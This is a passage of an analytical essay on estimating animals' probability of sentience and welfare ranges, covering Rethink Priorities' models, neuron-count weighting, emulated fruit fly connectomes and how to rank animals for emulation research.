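In expectation, the carp's hour is as bad as about five minutes at the bottom of the human range, and the bee's hour is as bad as about four and a half minutes there. By the medians, too, the bee is more likely to be sentient (0.422 versus 0.328), but the carp has the higher product of probability and intensity (0.087 versus 0.071).

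Changing the share of the range can reverse the order again. If the experiment took the carp only 40 percent of the way down its range, its expected harm would be 0.070, less than the bee's. The share is also the only one of the three numbers that a laboratory controls.

The formula assumes that neutral lies in the middle of every animal's range. If a human's range runs from −50 to 50, a hen's, at 0.1 of that width, might run from −5 to 5 or from −9 to 1. The welfare range is the same in both cases, but the worst pain is 1.8 times as bad in the second. Nobody knows which animals, if any, have lopsided ranges. Rethink Priorities also sets the top of the human range at the average welfare of a healthy person, not at the greatest pleasure anyone can feel. The bottom mirrors the top, so it is not necessarily the pain of the worst torture.

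### From traits to a welfare range

No instrument measures how intense a feeling is, so Rethink Priorities looked for traits that might vary with intensity. The team explains in *The Welfare Range Table* that it began with three theories of what good and bad feelings are for. Such feelings might help an animal recognise what helps or threatens it, compare options on a common scale, or learn. The team chose more than 90 traits with some connection to these functions, such as parental care, anxiety-like behaviour and the ability to drop a response that no longer brings a reward.

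Specialists then searched for evidence of each trait in 11 farmed species. If nobody had studied a trait in the species itself, they looked at its family and then its order. They aimed to spend an hour on each trait in each species, but often took two or three hours.

A consistency check found that the team had sometimes held animals to different standards. Honeybees had received a "lean yes" for transitive inference (working out that A beats C from knowing that A beats B and B beats C), while pigs had received a "lean no". The team decided that the lower standard was reasonable and changed the pigs to "lean yes". Other reviewers rechecked 15 percent of the traits for each species. They changed a few unknowns to "lean yes" but never changed a yes to a no or a no to a yes.

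Duffy turned the verdicts into numbers in five steps:

1. Simulate which traits an animal has, as in the calculation of its probability of sentience, and again score unknown traits as zero.
2. Add up the traits. Those that the team was confident about count five times as much as the others.
3. Put the total through a formula and divide by the result for a human, who is assumed to have every trait.
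4. Adjust for the speed of perception.
5. Multiply by the probability of sentience.

The formula in the third step differs between models. One uses the total, so an animal with half the human total has a range of 0.5. Another cubes the total, so the same animal has a range of 0.125. The undiluted experience model divides the score for feeling by the score for cognition, on the idea that thinking can dilute feeling. An animal with 60 percent of the human score for feeling and 40 percent of the human score for cognition gets 1.5, more than a human.

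Rethink Priorities says in its own defence that scoring unknown traits as zero works against animals. That is true when a model adds traits up, but the third model divides by the cognitive score, so every cognitive trait that nobody has studied widens the animal's range.

Duffy gave eight models equal weight. Rethink Priorities had left out several others, including one that gives every sentient animal the same welfare range as a human, because critics could accuse the organisation of biasing the results in favour of animals.

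The adjustment for speed is based on the rate at which a flickering light starts to look steady, which differs between species. An animal that can follow a faster flicker may also have more experience in each second. In work for Rethink Priorities, Jason Schukraft estimated a 70 percent chance that the speed of experience differs between species in a morally relevant way and a 40 percent chance that flicker rate tracks it. Multiplying these gives 28 percent, so the adjustment counts only 28 percent of the difference in flicker rate. An animal whose flicker rate is twice the human one therefore gets a range 28 percent wider.

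### What the estimates look like

The figures below are sentience-adjusted welfare ranges, which means they already include the probability of sentience. A committee would multiply them only by the share of the negative range that an animal reaches.

| Animal | Median | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Pig | 0.515 | 0.005 to 1.031 |
| Chicken | 0.332 | 0.002 to 0.869 |
| Octopus | 0.213 | 0.004 to 1.471 |
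| Carp | 0.089 | 0 to 0.568 |
| Bee | 0.071 | 0 to 0.461 |
| Salmon | 0.056 | 0 to 0.513 |
| Shrimp | 0.031 | 0 to 1.149 |
| Black soldier fly | 0.013 | 0 to 0.196 |
| Silkworm | 0.002 | 0 to 0.073 |

A chicken's 0.332 compares how intense a chicken's feelings and a person's feelings can get at one moment. It doesn't account for how long a life lasts or what else makes it valuable, so it doesn't mean that three chickens are worth one person.

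Rethink Priorities finds it implausible that bees have a wider range than salmon, but it let the result stand. It reasoned that people may be biased towards vertebrates, that bees are very capable, and that the plausible figures for the two animals overlap so much that the difference means little. It also saw no way to adjust the scores without being arbitrary.

This is a reasonable defence, but the order also has a more mundane cause. If both animals are sentient, their ranges are almost the same (roughly 0.32 for the bee and 0.30 for the salmon). Salmon would rank above bees on the mean if their probability of sentience rose from 0.45 to 0.50, and Duffy had to use the crab figure as the starting probability for salmon, so the result is poor evidence that a fish feels less than a bee.

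The probability of sentience matters even more at the extremes. When welfare range is multiplied by the probability of sentience, a pig's mean is about 27 times a silkworm's. The pig's probability of sentience is 11 times as high, so the welfare ranges themselves differ by a factor of only about 2.4. This division is rough because Duffy replaced each model's results with a smooth curve before combining them. Still, Buhler wants the debate to be about welfare ranges, but most of the difference between a pig and a silkworm in the best-known estimates comes from the probability of sentience.

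Rethink Priorities calls the numbers placeholders and is more confident in some broad claims, which all assume that the animals are sentient. It gives a 70 percent chance that the ranges of the farmed vertebrates it studied are within a factor of two of each other, and a 65 percent chance that they are within a factor of ten of a human's. It gives a 60 percent chance that the invertebrates' ranges are within a factor of a hundred of these vertebrates' ranges. The team suspects that fish scored below pigs and chickens largely because scientists have studied them less.

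The table gives medians, but expected harm is calculated from means, and Duffy's means put the species in a different order. The shrimp rises from eighth of the 11 species, below the bee, to fourth, with a mean of 0.190 against the bee's 0.148. The octopus also passes the chicken. The shrimp's median is low because most simulations give it a narrow range, but a few, probably those using the undiluted experience model, raise its mean by giving it a range wider than a human's.

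### Giving neuron counts one vote in nine

Duffy also calculated the effect of adding a ninth model, which sets the welfare range equal to the neuron ratio, with the same weight as each of the other eight. The published table includes this model. The figures below differ slightly from the table's because they come from a separate run of the simulation.

| Animal | Median without neuron counts | Median with | Mean without | Mean with |
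|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pig | 0.565 | 0.512 | 0.548 | 0.484 |
| Chicken | 0.368 | 0.327 | 0.368 | 0.326 |
| Octopus | 0.271 | 0.238 | 0.380 | 0.349 |
| Carp | 0.107 | 0.087 | 0.199 | 0.175 |
| Bee | 0.100 | 0.071 | 0.165 | 0.148 |
| Salmon | 0.079 | 0.055 | 0.157 | 0.136 |
| Silkworm | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.020 | 0.018 |

The neuron model's estimate for a bee is close to zero. Even an estimate of exactly zero would lower the mean by only a ninth, or 11 percent, because the other models keep eight ninths of the weight. That would take the bee's mean from 0.165 to about 0.147, and the simulation gives 0.148. (Random variation between runs makes some of the other drops slightly larger or smaller than a ninth.) The mistake in the bee's neuron ratio therefore makes no visible difference here, since the model contributes practically nothing whether the ratio is one in a hundred thousand or one in a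 million.

The bee's median falls much further, by 29 percent. Adding one result at the bottom of the list for every nine already there moves the median down to what was about the 44th percentile. Many of the bee's results are small, so a short move down the list reaches noticeably lower values.

Including neuron counts changes the bottom of the interval most. Without them, the pig's 5th percentile is 0.199. With them, it is 0.005, which is the pig's neuron count divided by a human's. Most of the lower part of the published interval, which runs from 0.005 to 1.031, comes from this one model, which doesn't use the other evidence about pigs. The interval's width therefore makes that evidence look less informative than it is.

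Laing (2024), in *Is RP's Moral Weights Project too animal friendly?*, thinks neuron counts deserved more weight. Laing runs a charity that helps people and admits to being on the human side of the debate. Laing estimates that giving neuron counts more weight would have lowered the project's results by a factor of 1.5 to 5. But a model that predicts almost zero must have about a third of the total weight to lower a mean by a factor of 1.5, 80 percent to lower it by a factor of 5, and 90 percent to lower it by a factor of 10. Grilo commented on Laing's post that reductions this large require practically disregarding the other models.

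### The weights in the book

In 2024 Rethink Priorities turned the project into a book, *Weighing animal welfare*. Its editor, the philosopher Bob Fischer, writes in *New Open Access Book* that the basic method is unchanged and that many farmed animals can probably have pains not much less intense than a human's. But the weights given to the models are quite different. Grilo quotes the book as giving 30 percent to a neurophysiological model, 10 percent to an equality model and 60 percent to a simple additive model.

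The neurophysiological model differs from a neuron count, so its 30 percent weight can't be compared directly with the earlier one ninth. Adding the equality model makes a clearer difference. The team left it out of the earlier estimates but now gives it a tenth of the weight, so every sentient animal has a weighted average range of at least 0.1, even if the other two models give it a range of zero.

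An average therefore responds very differently to high and low predictions. A model with a tenth of the weight can lower the result by only a tenth if its prediction is low, but can raise it from almost nothing to 0.1 if its prediction is high. With that weight, the equality model would give a nematode at least 0.0068 at its mean probability of sentience of 0.068, which is nearly two million times its neuron ratio.

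Grilo mainly objects that such weights are close to arbitrary. The book seems to explain them in a single line, and people who don't know how to weight three models rarely give any of them less than a few percent. Grilo imagines asking seven-year-olds which exponent describes how gravity weakens with distance: −2 (the right answer), −20 or −200. If 60 percent chose the first and 20 percent chose each of the others, the average would be −45.2, but it would only summarize their guesses.

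The comparison is a fair warning against trusting an average. But physicists know which of the children are wrong because they can measure gravity, whereas nobody can measure a bee's welfare range to find out which of the models is as wrong as the answer of −200.

Grilo would instead make a model's weight shrink about as fast as its prediction grows. For predictions of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, 10⁻¹⁰ and 1, Grilo would choose weights of nearly 1, about 10⁻¹⁰ and about 10⁻¹⁰⁰. The model with the lowest prediction therefore determines the answer. Adding that model cuts the third model's weight from about 10⁻¹⁰ to about 10⁻¹⁰⁰, so anyone could reduce an animal's estimated welfare to almost nothing by proposing a model with an even lower prediction.

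Michael St. Jules mentions a related difficulty, the two envelopes problem, in the discussion of Buhler's post. Suppose a bee's range is equally likely to be the same as a human's or a hundred-thousandth of it. If the human's range is fixed at 1, the bee's expected range is about 0.5, so two bees count as much as a person. If the bee's range is fixed at 1 instead, the same beliefs give the human an expected range of about 50,000, so a person counts as much as 50,000 bees. Rethink Priorities fixes the human range, which makes some sense because people know what human pain feels like, but this choice makes small animals look more important.

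### Whether the traits measure intensity

Laing found that multiplying an animal's probability of sentience by the share of behavioural traits it has gives almost the same medians as the full set of models. If the traits are a poor guide to intensity, combining them in eight different ways won't improve the estimates much.

Laing objects that a trait counts in full as soon as an animal shows it. A pig with anxiety-like behaviour gets the same score for it as a person, although the person's anxiety may be more intense. Laing guesses that a discount for this would make the estimates 2 to 10 times lower. With the changes for neuron counts and the theory of welfare included, they would be 5 to 500 times lower. Laing argues only that the decisions all moved the estimates in the same direction, not that any one of them was wrong.

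Fischer replied that what matters is whether the decisions were wrong. A discount needs a principled basis, or people will apply their biases. Fischer also listed choices that disadvantaged animals, such as scoring unknowns as zero and ignoring abilities that humans lack, like sensing magnetic fields. Laing doubts that these choices would change the results by more than a factor of two.

The choice of welfare theory is less of a problem for emulation research. Rethink Priorities assumed that only good and bad feelings matter, while other theories also count things like friendship or achievement. Its *Theories of Welfare and Welfare Range Estimates* argues that dropping this assumption would probably change the estimated differences between humans and animals by less than a factor of ten. A committee trying to prevent suffering can keep the assumption, because suffering is the part of welfare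 it is asking about.

Traits that come in degrees are a more serious problem, because the team recorded only whether an animal had each one. Reversal learning, for example, is the ability to switch away from a response that is no longer rewarded. Rethink Priorities accepts that if this ability had ten levels and shrimps reached only the second, the estimates could change significantly. It didn't try to grade most traits because it feared that a scale for something like parental care would introduce human biases.

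It is also unclear why having many kinds of feeling should widen the range. Rethink Priorities counts emotional variety partly because feelings might add up, so that extreme pain with shame would be worse than extreme pain alone. But extreme pain may leave no attention for shame. In that case, an animal's worst moment depends on its worst single feeling, and the number of emotions it can have is a poor guide to how bad that moment is. St. Jules would look first at panic-like behaviour, which the review found in pigs and chickens but couldn't confirm in shrimps. This seems sensible, since a panicking animal has abandoned almost everything else it was doing.

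*The acuity problem* (2026) takes the objection further, arguing that most of the evidence concerns the resolution of an animal's feelings (how many levels it can distinguish), not their range. Its example is an ant whose fear of drowning is only as strong as its slight hunger, so it may risk its life for a leaf floating on a puddle. Evolution could fix this by adding a level for drowning between slight hunger and starvation, or by making starvation feel worse and using its old level for drowning. Either change would improve the ant's choices, but only the second would widen the range of its feelings.

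The essay questions whether evolution would avoid unnecessarily severe pain because it could distract an animal from other needs. It argues that an animal about to starve should probably ignore everything else, so a signal that is too strong may harm it less than one that is too weak. It also questions the idea that intense pain takes more energy to produce than mild pain. These arguments don't show that the number of levels and the width of the range are unrelated, but they do show that nobody knows how closely the two are linked, and any table that converts traits into ranges has to assume an answer.

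On one set of assumptions that the essay cites, someone trying to do the most good should help farmed insects before chickens unless a chicken's range is at least 8.5 times an insect's. Evidence about the number of levels can't show whether it is.

Even with perfect measurements of behaviour and physiology, we might not be able to tell which of two animals feels more. Browning (2023) argues in *Welfare comparisons within and across species* that a difference in the data could mean the animals differ in how much they feel, or in how strongly they show the same feeling. If a stressed hen's hormone levels triple and a stressed trout's only double, the hen may be suffering more, or her body may react more strongly to equal suffering.

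### Tiny ranges and enormous numbers

A small welfare range can still lead to drastic conclusions if there are enough animals. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, suppose that an insect has a millionth of a human's capacity for good and bad feelings. There are about 10¹⁹ insects, so together they would have the capacity of 10¹³ humans, more than a thousand times the world's population. Anyone who thinks moral concern should be proportional to this capacity would have to give insects as a group far more concern than humans. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong don't say whether to accept this conclusion or to reject the principles that lead to it.

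One reply is that the probabilities involved aren't tiny. Rethink Priorities sees no good argument for putting the probability of sentience below 1 percent for any of the invertebrates it studied, and people wear seatbelts to guard against much smaller chances. This answers the objection to acting on remote possibilities, but someone who grants that insects are sentient may still doubt that any number of very faint pains can add up to one terrible one. Buhler notes that even for a single person, it is hard to say how many pinpricks would be worse than torture.

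A 1 percent chance that an animal suffers as intensely as a human and a certainty that it suffers a hundredth as intensely both give an expected harm of 0.01, but the risks differ. If a laboratory ran a thousand copies of an emulated fly, either all of them would be sentient or none would. The first case would therefore mean a 99 percent chance of no harm and a 1 percent chance that all thousand suffer as intensely as a human. In the second case, all thousand would certainly suffer, but only faintly. A committee that most wants to avoid a disaster has good reason to be stricter about the first case, so it should record the probability of sentience and the range of intensity separately, as well as their product.

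## Judging whether an emulation inherits the animal's capacity to suffer

All of these probabilities and welfare ranges are for living animals. A committee that wants a figure for an emulated fly has to start from the living fly's figure and decide how much of it to keep. Keeping all of it makes sense only if the software does the things that the figure is based on. For instance, a living fly scores higher because it can learn to avoid harm, so a model that can't learn should score lower.

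### The fly that played Doom

*Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2026), published on 3 September 2026, presents the final version of a map of the male fruit fly's central nervous system, covering about 166,700 neurons. According to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026), it is the first fly map in which an intact neck joins the brain to the nerve cord, so researchers can follow a signal from the eyes to the legs. Making the map took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour.

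Anyone can download the map, and within days people had connected it to video games. Huxiu's *全球首个雄性果蝇完整神经连接图发布，数字果蝇进入游戏世界* (2026) credits the first popular demonstration to Evan Sinclair Smith, a computer science student at Georgia Tech, who put the fly into Minecraft. Events in the game stimulated a model of the fly's neurons, and the resulting activity influenced whether the fly flew, groomed itself or looked for food. *Google mapped the brain and nervous system of a fruit fly* (Bentley, 2026) reported a week after the map's release that other versions were playing Doom, Super Mario 64 and the rhythm game Beat Saber. People involved publicly described the results as real wiring plus human-written rules, not a copied consciousness.

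### How the simulated neurons work

Most such models treat each neuron in the same simple way, known as "leaky integrate-and-fire". Each neuron adds up its inputs, gradually loses what it has added up, and fires if the total gets high enough. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to an earlier map of a female fly's brain, with 127,400 neurons.

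1. Every neuron starts at a resting voltage of −52 millivolts and stays silent until something stimulates it.
2. When a neuron fires, each neuron it connects to receives a push 1.8 milliseconds later. The push equals the number of synapses between the two neurons times 0.275 millivolts. It is positive if the first neuron excites others and negative if it inhibits them.
3. The push fades over a few milliseconds. Meanwhile it shifts the receiving neuron's voltage, which then drifts back towards rest.
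4. If the voltage reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires, returns to −52 and can't respond for 2.2 milliseconds.

Two equations describe the third step:

change in voltage per millisecond = (push − (voltage − resting voltage)) ÷ 20

change in push per millisecond = −push ÷ 5

Suppose one neuron has 100 excitatory synapses onto another. Each time the first neuron fires, it delivers an input of 27.5 millivolts to the second. The input fades faster than the voltage can follow, so the second neuron's voltage rises by only about 4.3 millivolts, to −47.7, and it doesn't fire. If another input arrives 10 milliseconds after the first, the two together raise the voltage above −45 millivolts and the second neuron fires.

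The researchers tuned only one number, 0.275, choosing it so that a certain amount of sugar would make one feeding neuron fire at about 80 percent of its maximum rate. The other numbers came from the map or from earlier research.

For something so simple, the model does well. Stimulating its sugar-sensing neurons activates the motor neuron that lifts the fly's proboscis, as happens in a living fly. When the researchers shuffled the connection strengths at random, this happened in only 1 of 100 simulations. They compared 164 of the model's predictions with experiments, and 91 percent were right. (The figure falls to 84 percent without one large group of tests in which the right answer was usually that nothing would happen.)

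So we can learn something about a brain's function from its wiring. The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0* describes a long debate about how much, and mentions a model of the fly's visual system that correctly predicted which neurons respond to which sights. But Shiu and colleagues tested feeding and grooming, which are close to reflexes, and a fly can groom itself even without a head.

### What the wiring map leaves out

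Even the wiring map is incomplete. In the 2025 preprint of the male fly map, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*, only 40.1 percent of the connections the software detected have a checked neuron at both ends. Most of the ends that lack one are on the receiving side.

The map doesn't show how strong each synapse is, so the model gives them all the same strength. That strength is fixed, so the model leaves out the changes that happen as a living fly learns.

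Real neurons differ from one another in ways that a single set of numbers can't capture. Many cells in a fly's visual system don't fire pulses, and in the model they pass nothing on. *Fly Rig Anatomy* (2026) describes a version of the male fly with a webcam for eyes and a small walking machine for a body. The neurons that should have carried vision to the rest of the brain fired about once a second, whatever was in front of the webcam. The builder had to use ordinary software to detect movement in the picture and then stimulate neurons further along the pathway.

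In the same model, any fairly strong stimulus sets off a loop of about 410 cells in the areas for smell and memory. The cells then fire 400 times a second and never stop, a fault that arises because simulated neurons don't fatigue.

In some animals a single neuron does several jobs at once. Birch gives the example of a nematode steering towards a smell. One part of a neuron tracks the position of the worm's head, another tracks the strength of the smell, and the neuron combines the two. A simulated neuron with one voltage can't do this, so a model of the worm could include all 302 neurons and still get the steering wrong.

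Chemical signals are probably the model's most serious omission for judging suffering. It ignores neuropeptides, which can act on distant cells, and treats dopamine and serotonin as if they simply excited the next neuron. Shiu and colleagues found that living flies need a cell type called Usnea to start feeding, although the model predicted that silencing it would make no difference. When they disrupted a gene that these cells need to make neuropeptides, the flies behaved as though Usnea had been silenced, so the cells seem to act through neuropeptides. Dopamine may matter even more for valence, since blocking it removed the apparent optimism of bumblebees that had received a treat.

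The modellers also have to guess how some chemicals affect neurons. Glutamate can excite or inhibit a fly's neurons, and Shiu and colleagues assumed that it always inhibits them. When they assumed instead that it excites them, bitter tastes no longer suppressed the simulated fly's feeding.

Electrical connections between neurons are missing too, because they don't show up in the images. Machine Learning for Science (2024), which describes another fly model, also lists glial cells, which support neurons and influence their activity, among the omissions.

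### The same neurons without the same abilities

Anyone who weights animals by neuron count would have to give the male fly model the same weight as the living fly. A model with its connections shuffled would also get that weight, although it barely responds to sugar. Most of the neurons in Shiu and colleagues' model stayed inactive in their tests. The strongest sugar stimulus activated only 455 of the 127,400.

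The eight criteria for sentience give a different result. The middle column below shows how flies did on them in the 2022 review of insects, and the last column is a judgement about a model that has only fixed wiring and identical neurons.

| Criterion | Living flies | Wiring-only model |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Nociceptors | Met | Wiring partly copied |
| 2. Integrative brain regions | Met | Wiring partly copied |
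| 3. Connections between them | Met | Wiring partly copied |
| 4. Response to drugs | Met | Nothing for a drug to act on |
| 5. Trade-offs | Met | Not shown |
| 6. Protecting an injury | Not met | Not shown |
| 7. Associative learning | Met | Impossible, as connections never change |
| 8. Valuing a painkiller | Not met | Impossible without 4 and 7 |

The model's apparent trade-off between sugar and bitter tastes doesn't seem to meet the criterion, which excludes reflexes that another stimulus can switch off. Bitter tastes weaken the model's response to sugar, and a strong enough bitter taste stops it altogether.

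A committee would be mistaken to count copied wiring as meeting the first three criteria, which would give the model a grade of "substantial evidence", the same as a living bee. Anatomy counts as evidence in a living animal because the cells are known to work, and an animal with the right brain regions presumably uses them. But in the model, large parts of the visual system are inactive.

A zero in the last column is fair for a model with fixed connections, because its builders know that it can't learn. The gaps in the evidence about shrimps are different, because nobody knows whether a shrimp would seek out a painkiller.

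### When a trained program plays the game

Videos of a fly playing Doom are weak evidence that the model can do much more than extend its proboscis. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault looked at the code behind several such demonstrations and found that most of them don't have a working loop from the senses through the connectome to movement (*Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, 2026). The creator of the Beat Saber fly said that it had trained too heavily on one song and couldn't play others, and that it made little use of what it saw.

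Other projects add a controller, a separate program that turns the neurons' activity into moves. Programmers train it by rewarding good results. A flexible enough controller can learn to play using almost any network, and Mineault thinks the connectome then doesn't matter.

*A real fly brain*, a browser demonstration that uses earlier fly maps, illustrates the difference. Normally the program slides the fly's body along at the speed the simulated brain selects, and the legs move without propelling it. When this shortcut is turned off, the fly turns on the spot and gets almost nowhere. A trained controller can make it walk on its legs, but the fly still needs help to keep its balance.

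Suppose somebody trains a controller to keep an emulated fly alive in Doom. The fly will probably retreat when hit and avoid places where it was hit before, because the programmer rewarded the controller for survival. On video, this would look like learning from harm, but an ordinary game-playing program would learn the same behavior without emulating a fly.

Birch describes a similar problem with chatbots, which have learned from human writing how a person with feelings talks, and recommends discounting any sign of sentience that a system may have learned this way. But Birch would take it seriously if simulated creatures began tending their wounds after thousands of generations of artificial evolution, with no insects to imitate and nobody aiming for that result.

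The builders can test where a behaviour comes from by shuffling the connections, as Shiu and colleagues did, retraining the controller and checking whether the fly plays any worse. If it doesn't, we can't learn anything about the fly's wiring from how it plays.

Even behaviour that comes from the wiring may be too simple to indicate a capacity to suffer. In 2014 the OpenWorm project, which is trying to emulate the nematode, used an early model to control a Lego robot. The robot stopped when something touched its nose, although nobody had programmed it to, but a bumper switch would have the same effect.

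### People who felt uneasy

Some people were still uncomfortable with the demonstrations. Mineault mentions a Reddit user who thought people were torturing the virtual fly, and replies flatly that virtual fly brains are not conscious. The faults in the models are a good reason to think consciousness very unlikely, but they can't quite rule it out, since nobody knows which features of a brain produce feeling.

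Webb is mainly bothered by the lack of respect. People who treat a fly's nervous system as a toy may do the same when the map comes from a cat or a human baby, and a later program based on these experiments might be sentient. Webb doesn't want the experiments to stop, but would like people to start practising gratitude, even in small ways. This concern is about human habits, so it would stand even if every model so far felt nothing.

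### Whether a perfect copy would feel anything

Better models will fix some of these faults. But philosophers and neuroscientists disagree about whether a model would feel anything even if it reproduced everything a fly does through the same internal processes.

Sandberg bases his analogy between emulated and living animals on a principle of "assuming the most". He argues that people should assume an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original and treat it accordingly, for example by giving an emulated mouse a virtual painkiller whenever a living mouse would need a real one. He reasons that being kind to software that feels nothing usually requires little sacrifice, while hurting software that does feel could be terrible.

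Caution about emulations could also harm living animals. Emulations might one day replace animals in experiments, but rules that made them as troublesome to use as real mice could keep real mice in laboratories. The principle also doesn't specify how accurate a model must be to count as an emulation, so a strict reading might cover every copy of the Doom fly.

Birch proposes that if a neuron-by-neuron emulation of an insect, fish or mouse behaves in all the ways that made the living animal a sentience candidate, the emulation should be a candidate too. An emulated nematode would not qualify, because the living worm is only an investigation priority. Birch wants laboratories to get a licence for this kind of work and to publish any signs of sentience they see, but doesn't want to ban it, partly because it could spare living animals. Candidates need not be equally likely to be sentient, and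 in an interview with 80,000 Hours, Birch gave the living animal a higher probability of sentience than its emulation.

The case that an emulation could feel rests on functionalism, the view that only the interactions between neurons matter. In a well-known argument for this view, David Chalmers imagines surgeons replacing a person's neurons one at a time with chips that respond in exactly the same way. The person behaves as before and still complains of a headache. If the feelings had faded, the person would be badly wrong about their own headache without any change in how they think, which is hard to believe.

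Functionalists can still doubt that today's emulated flies feel anything, because they disagree about how much detail a copy needs. Some think the overall organisation is enough, such as a system that broadcasts information across the brain. A model could then leave out a lot of chemistry and still be sentient. Others think the processes inside each neuron matter, in which case a model neuron with one voltage is far too crude. Chalmers's argument doesn't settle this, since it concerns chips that copy everything a neuron does to its neighbours.

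The neuroscientist Anil Seth doubts that even a perfect emulation of a brain would feel anything, because he thinks consciousness probably depends on being alive. Neurons have to keep themselves alive, and much of what a brain does is keep a body within safe limits. On this view, feelings such as pain and hunger arise from this work of staying alive, which software doesn't do. Simulating a brain may not produce any feeling, just as simulating a rainstorm doesn't make anything wet.

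The rainstorm comparison assumes that feeling is more like wetness, which a simulation doesn't produce, than like addition, which a simulated calculator really does perform. The two sides disagree about that assumption, so the comparison doesn't give functionalists a reason to change their minds.

Integrated information theory gives another reason for doubt, because it ties consciousness to the hardware rather than the program. An ordinary processor uses the same circuits to simulate a few neurons at a time, and the connections between them exist only as numbers in memory, so its physical structure is nothing like that of a fly's brain. According to the theory, the computer would therefore feel next to nothing, however accurate the program. The same network might feel something if engineers built it from electronic neurons joined by real wires.

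### How much of the score to carry over

A committee can't settle these disagreements, but it can ask the builders of an emulation some fairly simple questions.

1. What does the model contain besides wiring? Measured synaptic strengths, different kinds of cell, and chemicals such as dopamine all justify keeping more of the animal's score.
2. Which of the animal's abilities has anyone found in the model itself? It is safer to test learning with rewards before trying anything unpleasant, in case the model can suffer.
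3. Does the behaviour disappear when someone shuffles the connections? If it doesn't, it shouldn't count.
4. Can a bad state end? A living fly's neurons tire, but the loop in *Fly Rig Anatomy* runs for ever. If a model can feel at all, a fault like this might produce something worse than the animal ever experiences, so the animal's welfare range isn't a safe upper limit.
5. What hardware does it run on? This matters to anyone who gives integrated information theory some weight.
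6. How fast does it run, and how many copies are there? On a graphics card, the webcam fly gets through almost an hour and a half of fly time in an hour.

The answers to the first three questions affect the probability that the model is sentient. Suppose a committee starts with Duffy's median probability of 0.33 that a fruit fly is sentient. It thinks there is a 50 percent chance that software on an ordinary computer can feel anything, and a 5 percent chance that a wiring-only model has kept whatever matters for sentience. The model's probability of sentience is then 0.33 × 0.5 × 0.05, or about 0.008. For a much more faithful emulation, with a 90 percent chance of having kept what matters, the probability is about 0.15.

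The percentages are invented, but they show which disagreements affect a ranking. The 50 percent applies to every animal's emulation on the same kind of computer, so changing it raises or lowers all the estimates together. Differences in the emulations' accuracy can change the order. A wiring-only model of a pig, with the same 5 percent chance, would have about a 0.02 probability of being sentient, lower than the faithful fly emulation's, even though Duffy's median for a living pig is 0.97.

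## Ordering the same animals by neuron count and by evidence

To isolate the effect of the measure, suppose that all the emulations are equally faithful, so a committee only has to rank the living animals from lowest to highest welfare risk. The ten animals are the nematode, fruit fly, ant, cockroach, honeybee, carp, mouse, chicken, octopus and human.

### Ten animals in four orders

Each cell below gives an animal's rank, followed by the figure it is based on. The neuron counts are those discussed earlier, using the middle of the range for the ant and Duffy's figure of 0.00016 of the human count for the carp. The probabilities of sentience also come from Duffy. The last column gives Rethink Priorities' published median sentience-adjusted welfare ranges.

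| Animal | Neurons | Median probability of sentience | 95th percentile | Sentience-adjusted welfare range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nematode | 1 (302) | 1 (0.004) | 1 (0.268) | No estimate |
| Ant | 2 (100,000) | 3 (0.234) | 3 (0.580) | No estimate |
| Fruit fly | 3 (139,255) | 5 (0.329) | 6 (0.919) | No estimate |
| Honeybee | 4 (810,000) | 6 (0.422) | 4 (0.905) | 1 (0.071) |
| Cockroach | 5 (1.2 million) | 2 (0.184) | 2 (0.570) | No estimate |
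| Carp | 6 (14 million) | 4 (0.328) | 5 (0.912) | 2 (0.089) |
| Mouse (pig's scores) | 7 (70 million) | 9 (0.973) | Joint 7 (0.990) | 5 (0.515) |
| Chicken | 8 (220 million) | 8 (0.904) | Joint 7 (0.990) | 4 (0.332) |
| Octopus | 9 (500 million) | 7 (0.775) | Joint 7 (0.990) | 3 (0.213) |
| Human | 10 (86 billion) | 10 (1) | 10 (1) | 6 (1) |

The human scores are assumed. Duffy didn't score mice, so the mouse's scores are borrowed. The pig's probability of sentience is a fairly safe substitute for the mouse's, because laboratory rats meet all eight of Birch and colleagues' criteria, and using the cow's median of 0.945 instead wouldn't change the mouse's rank.

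The pig is a much worse substitute for the mouse when estimating welfare range. It has about 30 times as many neurons, so using its figure for the mouse assumes that the extra neurons make no difference, which is the point in dispute. Using the fitted exponent of 0.188 instead gives the mouse a welfare range of 0.26, between those of the octopus and the chicken.

The fruit fly, ant, nematode and cockroach have no welfare range. The nematode and cockroach have no close relative among the 11 species that Rethink Priorities assessed. For the other two, it seems better to leave the gaps than to use the black soldier fly's range for the fruit fly and the honeybee's for the ant, since the black soldier fly's range is probably low partly because few people have studied it. Combining those mean ranges with the fruit fly's and ant's own mean probabilities of sentience would give about 0.07 for the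 fruit fly and 0.10 for the ant, putting the ant higher even though the fruit fly is more likely to be sentient.

### Which animals change places

The nematode, the chicken and the human have the same place by neuron count and by median probability. The other seven move.

The cockroach moves furthest. It has the most neurons of the four insects but the lowest median, so it goes from fifth to second.

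The fruit fly drops from third to fifth, behind the cockroach, which has nearly nine times as many neurons. It would also drop behind the ant on many published lists, because they give ants 250,000 neurons. On the better counts the ant was already ahead of the fly, and Raji and Potter's figure of 199,380 for the fly would widen the gap.

The carp moves from sixth to fourth, ahead of the fruit fly and the honeybee. Because the medians for the carp and the fruit fly differ by 0.001, a committee that followed the medians strictly would emulate a carp before a fruit fly, which has about a hundredth as many neurons.

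The carp's place is also hard to believe because a large part of Duffy's distribution for the probability that carp are sentient lies below 0.3, and Rethink Priorities itself sees no good argument for going that low for an adult carp. Duffy's median is only 0.328, and the 5th percentile is 0.081. The borrowed crab estimates are the likely cause. Without them, the carp would probably come after the honeybee, close to its place by neuron count.

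The octopus ranks ninth by evidence but seventh by neuron count, ahead of the chicken and the mouse. It has about seven times as many neurons as a mouse, and more than twice as many even without counting those in its arms. Excluding the arm neurons would put it behind the chicken but still ahead of the mouse. People are more confident that mice can suffer because mice are much more closely related to humans, which a neuron count doesn't reflect.

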